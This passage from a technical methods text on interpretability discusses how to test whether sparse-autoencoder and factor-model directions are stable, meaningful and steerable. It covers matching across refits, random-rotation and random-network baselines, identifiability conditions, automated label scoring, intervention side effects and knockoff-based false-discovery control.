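The matching in step 2 should allow for the differences that do not matter, which in a factor model are order and sign. Let a₁, …, aₖ and b₁, …, bₖ be the directions from two fits, all of length one. For a pairing π that gives each a its own b, the agreement is

(1/k) Σ |aᵢᵀb_π(i)|,

and the analyst uses the pairing that makes it largest. The Hungarian algorithm finds that pairing without trying all k! possibilities. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose this measure as a standard for sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder's coefficients cannot be negative, reversing a direction changes what it can represent, so there is a case for dropping the absolute value.

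Suppose the first fit gives three directions at right angles and the second gives

b₁ = −a₂, b₂ = 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₃ and b₃ = −0.6a₁ + 0.8a₃.

The cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| a₂ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The best pairing is a₁ with b₂, a₂ with b₁ and a₃ with b₃, which gives an agreement of (0.8 + 1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.87. In the second fit, a₂ has its sign reversed, and a₁ and a₃ are rotated by 37 degrees in the plane they span. If the analyst had first rotated the second fit freely to match the first, the agreement would have been 1, because both fits span the same space. That score would be correct for the subspace but would not show that two of the three axes had moved.

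Random axes can match an agreement as high as 0.87. When two perpendicular axes rotate within their plane, the best pairing puts each original axis within 45 degrees of a rotated one, ignoring sign, so the absolute cosine of each pair is at least 0.71. Its average over all rotations is 0.90. The cosine of 0.8 for a₁ and a₃ is therefore below the average for random axes in that plane. Several of the studies below count two directions as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7, a rule that cannot detect any rotation of two perpendicular axes whose signs are free.

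The cosine similarity expected by chance falls as the number of dimensions grows. In a ten-dimensional subspace, a random direction has an average absolute cosine of 0.61 with the nearest of ten perpendicular axes. In the OrtSAE comparison, random directions had a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.09. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore strong evidence of agreement between two large dictionaries but weak evidence within a small subspace.

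### Agreement between autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 directions, on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They counted a direction as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same direction in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their directions. Autoencoders with 131,000 directions trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

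Comparing more autoencoders reduced the share of directions without a counterpart, but only slowly. Among nine trained on the same Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the directions in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and with more active directions per token, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features a network uses.

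Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained autoencoders with 16,384 directions on Pythia-160M's residual stream, using the TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients. The average cosine between paired directions was 0.80, ranging from 0.96 for the most frequently active directions to 0.51 for the rarest. When a language model rated how similar the labels of paired directions were, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

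These results conflict less than they seem to, because an average cosine and a share of matches measure different things. If 80 percent of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.2, the average would be 0.80 even though a fifth of the directions had no real counterpart. Song and colleagues also used smaller dictionaries and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement.

They support their case with a theorem that sparse coefficients can determine a dictionary up to order and scale. But for 16,384 directions with only two active at a time, the theorem would use a set of about 3.6 × 10¹⁶ activations, while the autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

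Agreement between runs can also be low when the learned directions are close to the true ones. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 160 directions on artificial data that had only 80 true ones. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between two runs was only 0.77. Because the autoencoders had more directions than the data, each run could learn a different approximation of the same true direction, and several of these approximations were good.

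The directions that fail to reappear seem to matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from their GPT-2 autoencoders, removing stable ones affected reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing unstable ones. This held even though they removed four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. About 8 percent of features were still unstable even after 10 billion tokens of training. An older design that penalises the size of the coefficients had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK.

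### Stable directions with unstable coefficients

Two autoencoders can have the same directions and still decompose an activation into different ones. Suppose there are three directions in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and two are active at a time. The activation (1.6, 0.8) equals both d₁ + d₃ and 1.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. One encoder could activate d₁ and d₃ and the other d₁ and d₂, and both autoencoders would reconstruct the activation perfectly.

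Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore define identifiability for both the dictionary D and the encoder f. Any two training runs on unlimited data must satisfy

‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D and ‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z

for almost every activation x, where ε_D and ε_z are small errors. The same signed permutation matrix Π must work for both conditions.

Accuracy alone does not always determine which directions an encoder activates. For some dictionaries, every continuous sparse encoder provably has an equally accurate alternative that activates different directions on a nonzero share of inputs.

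Their second theorem gives conditions that do guarantee both. The main one concerns the directions that are active in either of two randomly chosen inputs. For any coefficients z on those directions, the dictionary must roughly preserve length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The three directions above badly violate this condition, because 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂ − d₃ = 0. Two runs must produce nearly the same directions and coefficients if the condition holds, the directions occur in varied enough combinations, and the reconstruction error is small.

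To encourage this property, Nelson and colleagues add a penalty during training. For each activation, they take the set S of directions with the largest coefficients before the encoder discards any. S contains twice as many directions as the encoder will keep. The penalty is 2P/|S|, where P is the sum of squared cosines over all pairs of directions in S. It is therefore the usual orthogonality penalty, restricted to directions that are candidates for explaining the same activation.

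The method differs from the TopK design in two other ways. Coefficients can be negative, so one direction can represent both a concept and its opposite, and a more powerful encoder refines its coefficients over five steps. The table shows the results as the changes are added one at a time. Overlap is the number of directions active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Autoencoder | Artificial data, overlap | Artificial data, cosine | Pythia-160M, overlap | Pythia-160M, cosine | Pythia-160M, error |
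|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full design was almost perfectly stable. On Pythia-160M, negative coefficients alone worked best, raising the number of active directions that two runs shared from about 23 to 31 out of 40. Adding the penalty undid part of this gain. However, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.47 when a separate algorithm computed the coefficients from the learned dictionaries, and from 0.52 to 0.59 with the autoencoder's own encoder on an image model. The five-step encoder had the lowest error on Pythia-160M but was less stable than plain TopK, a result Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties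 in training the encoder.

Greater stability did not make concepts easier to find. On SAEBench's probing test, all four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on Pythia-160M.

### Random rotations and random directions

Step 3 repeats the later tests on randomly rotated axes, as in the labelling comparison proposed for Shafran and colleagues' regions. If the fitted axes are no better than random ones, they have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random rotations. If their score falls near the middle of the random rotations' scores, any success in labelling them comes from the subspace.

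Human labellers could not score a hundred sets of axes, so this comparison needs an automated measure that works for any direction. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) built one for image networks in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. It takes the five images with the highest values on a direction and uses another network to measure how similar they are to each other. A related test using the same similarity measure predicted human choices moderately well in early layers and less well in later ones.

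Autoencoders need a different kind of random baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with one part fixed at random values. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Probing uses only the best direction for each concept, and editing is measured with the RAVEL test.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
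|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept within 37 degrees of random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the baselines as matching the trained autoencoders. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The probing gaps are small, though, and a researcher who saw only a score of 0.69 would have no reason to suspect that the directions were random.

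The version that kept its directions within 37 degrees of random starting points did best, but training could still change those directions enough that they were not really random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any chosen direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas chance would give about 0.09. Completely random directions are a cleaner baseline, and they did much worse on editing.

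An edit that did nothing would get an editing score of 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the intended attribute and success at leaving the others alone. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so we can't use the results from that layer to judge whether the directions are meaningful.

Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that a method has found the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, most of them rare. Four sparse autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common.

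### Predicting activity from labels

Researchers usually have language models write and score the labels. In the OrtSAE study by Korznikov and colleagues, a model wrote each label from up to 15 texts that strongly activated the direction. A model then used the label to predict which of 100 other texts activated the direction. Fifty of them did, to varying degrees, and the other 50 were random texts that did not. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing gives about 0.5.

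A label that is too broad can still score well on this test because the comparison texts are random. Suppose a direction responds only to corgis but has the label "dogs", and one random text in a hundred mentions a dog. The label would be right on all 50 corgi texts and on an average of 49.5 of the 50 random ones, for a score of 0.995. Texts about other breeds would expose the error, as the contrasting prompts did in the *ICA Lens* study. The test needs a further change for factor models, because a Gaussian factor varies continuously. It should check whether the label predicts which of two texts has the higher value, including pairs in the middle of the range.

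Even directions from an untrained network can score well on automated tests of interpretability. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then judged whether the tokens marked in a text matched a direction's label. In many settings, the scores for the trained and random networks were similar, especially for the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

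Directions learned from a random network may be easy to label because a given word still produces a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can learn a direction for that word. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each direction responded to. In the trained network, this variety increased with depth, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. It was generally lower in the random networks and did not increase in the same way.

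Other tests separate trained from untrained networks better. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders for trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B. The trained network's label scores were only slightly higher, but its autoencoders did much better at probing for concepts. However, removing the features for one concept was more selective in the untrained network, the reverse of the expected result. Stability was a clearer sign of training in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments. On an untrained GPT-2, few features reappeared across seeds, although the features' labels could still score highly.

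Labels for random directions can also score well. Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder had an average label score of 0.90, against 0.87 for the best baseline. This can happen because a label describes when a direction is active, which the encoder determines, and an encoder can learn to respond to a sensible concept even when the direction it controls is random.

An automated score measures how well a label predicts a direction's activity, but it cannot show that the network learned or uses the direction. Any report of such a score should include the score for an untrained network and, in a factor model, for random rotations. The scores are still informative, since *SAEBench* found autoencoder directions significantly easier to label than individual neurons or principal components.

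A direction can also have a good label without being stable. One direction that Paulo and Belrose could not match between seeds responded to articles and other common words in legal and formal text. Its label scored 0.91, but its closest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.27, so someone who trained only that autoencoder would have missed it.

### Intervening and measuring side effects

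*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three properties to test by intervention. A direction is necessary for a concept if removing it removes the concept from the model's responses, and sufficient if activating it alone produces the concept. It is specific if its effects match the concept and nothing else. A direction that represents a concept can still fail the necessity test, for example because the network has another way to express the same concept.

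Rotated axes fail mainly on specificity. If French and legal text have perpendicular directions of equal strength and an analyst's axis lies halfway between them, a push of 10 along that axis adds 7.1 to each. The text would become both more French and more legal, but an analyst who measured only French would think the intervention had worked. The analyst also has to measure other concepts, fluency, and accuracy on unrelated tasks, as Miller and colleagues did with mathematics in their name swaps. Pushes of the same size along random directions in the subspace show how much disturbance to expect from any push of that size.

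A good label for a feature is a poor guide to whether intervening on that feature will work. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested this in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. To make TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M more stable, they added a small penalty on the squared weights. The decoder directions had a fixed length, so the penalty acted only on the encoder. Among features that remained usable, the share that reappeared across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

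The cost was that about 90 percent of the features died. Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 surviving features from each autoencoder, labelled them, and added each labelled direction to the model's activations on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged whether the text had moved towards the label:

| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Usable features | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Sampled features with a valid label | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
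| Successful steering | 6.3 percent (57 of 900) | 13.0 percent (72 of 555) |
| Correlation between label score and steering success | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Label scores had almost the same distribution in both autoencoders, even though steering success doubled with the penalty. Part of the doubling comes from leaving out 115 features without a valid label. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate with the penalty to 72 out of 900, or 8 percent. Even the higher correlation of 0.14 is weak, so a researcher who picked features by label score would gain little control over the model.

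Orthogonality does not seem to explain the improvement. The average absolute cosine between usable directions was 0.043 without the penalty and 0.042 with it. Jedryszek and Crook suspect the penalty works mostly by making the dictionary smaller, but they did not train a small autoencoder without the penalty to check.

### Testing many directions at once

An analyst who tests thousands of directions will find some that pass by chance. If none of 32,768 directions had anything to do with sentiment, about 1,640 would still pass a test at the 5 percent level. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits these false positives with knockoffs, a statistical method.

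A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they carry no extra information about the outcome. A classifier then receives all the originals and all the copies. For each feature j, let Wⱼ be the size of the original's weight minus the size of the copy's weight. If a feature is irrelevant, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values estimates how many large positive values are due to luck. The analyst selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

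(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below q.

Enkhbayar applied the method to 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the 512 most active features of a Pythia-70M autoencoder. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 features as relevant to whether a review was positive. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative values.

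The guarantee holds only if the copies match the features' true distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian, which poorly describes coefficients that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also treats the 383 rejected features as noise, but the method does not show that they are. A feature can be rejected because another feature carries the same information, or because its effect is real but too weak to pass the threshold.

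Knockoffs also cannot determine the axes. If two features both help predict sentiment, two mixtures of them usually will too, and the method could select either pair. Once matching across refits has shown which directions are stable, knockoffs are best suited to choosing which of them to put through the more demanding tests in steps 4 and 5.
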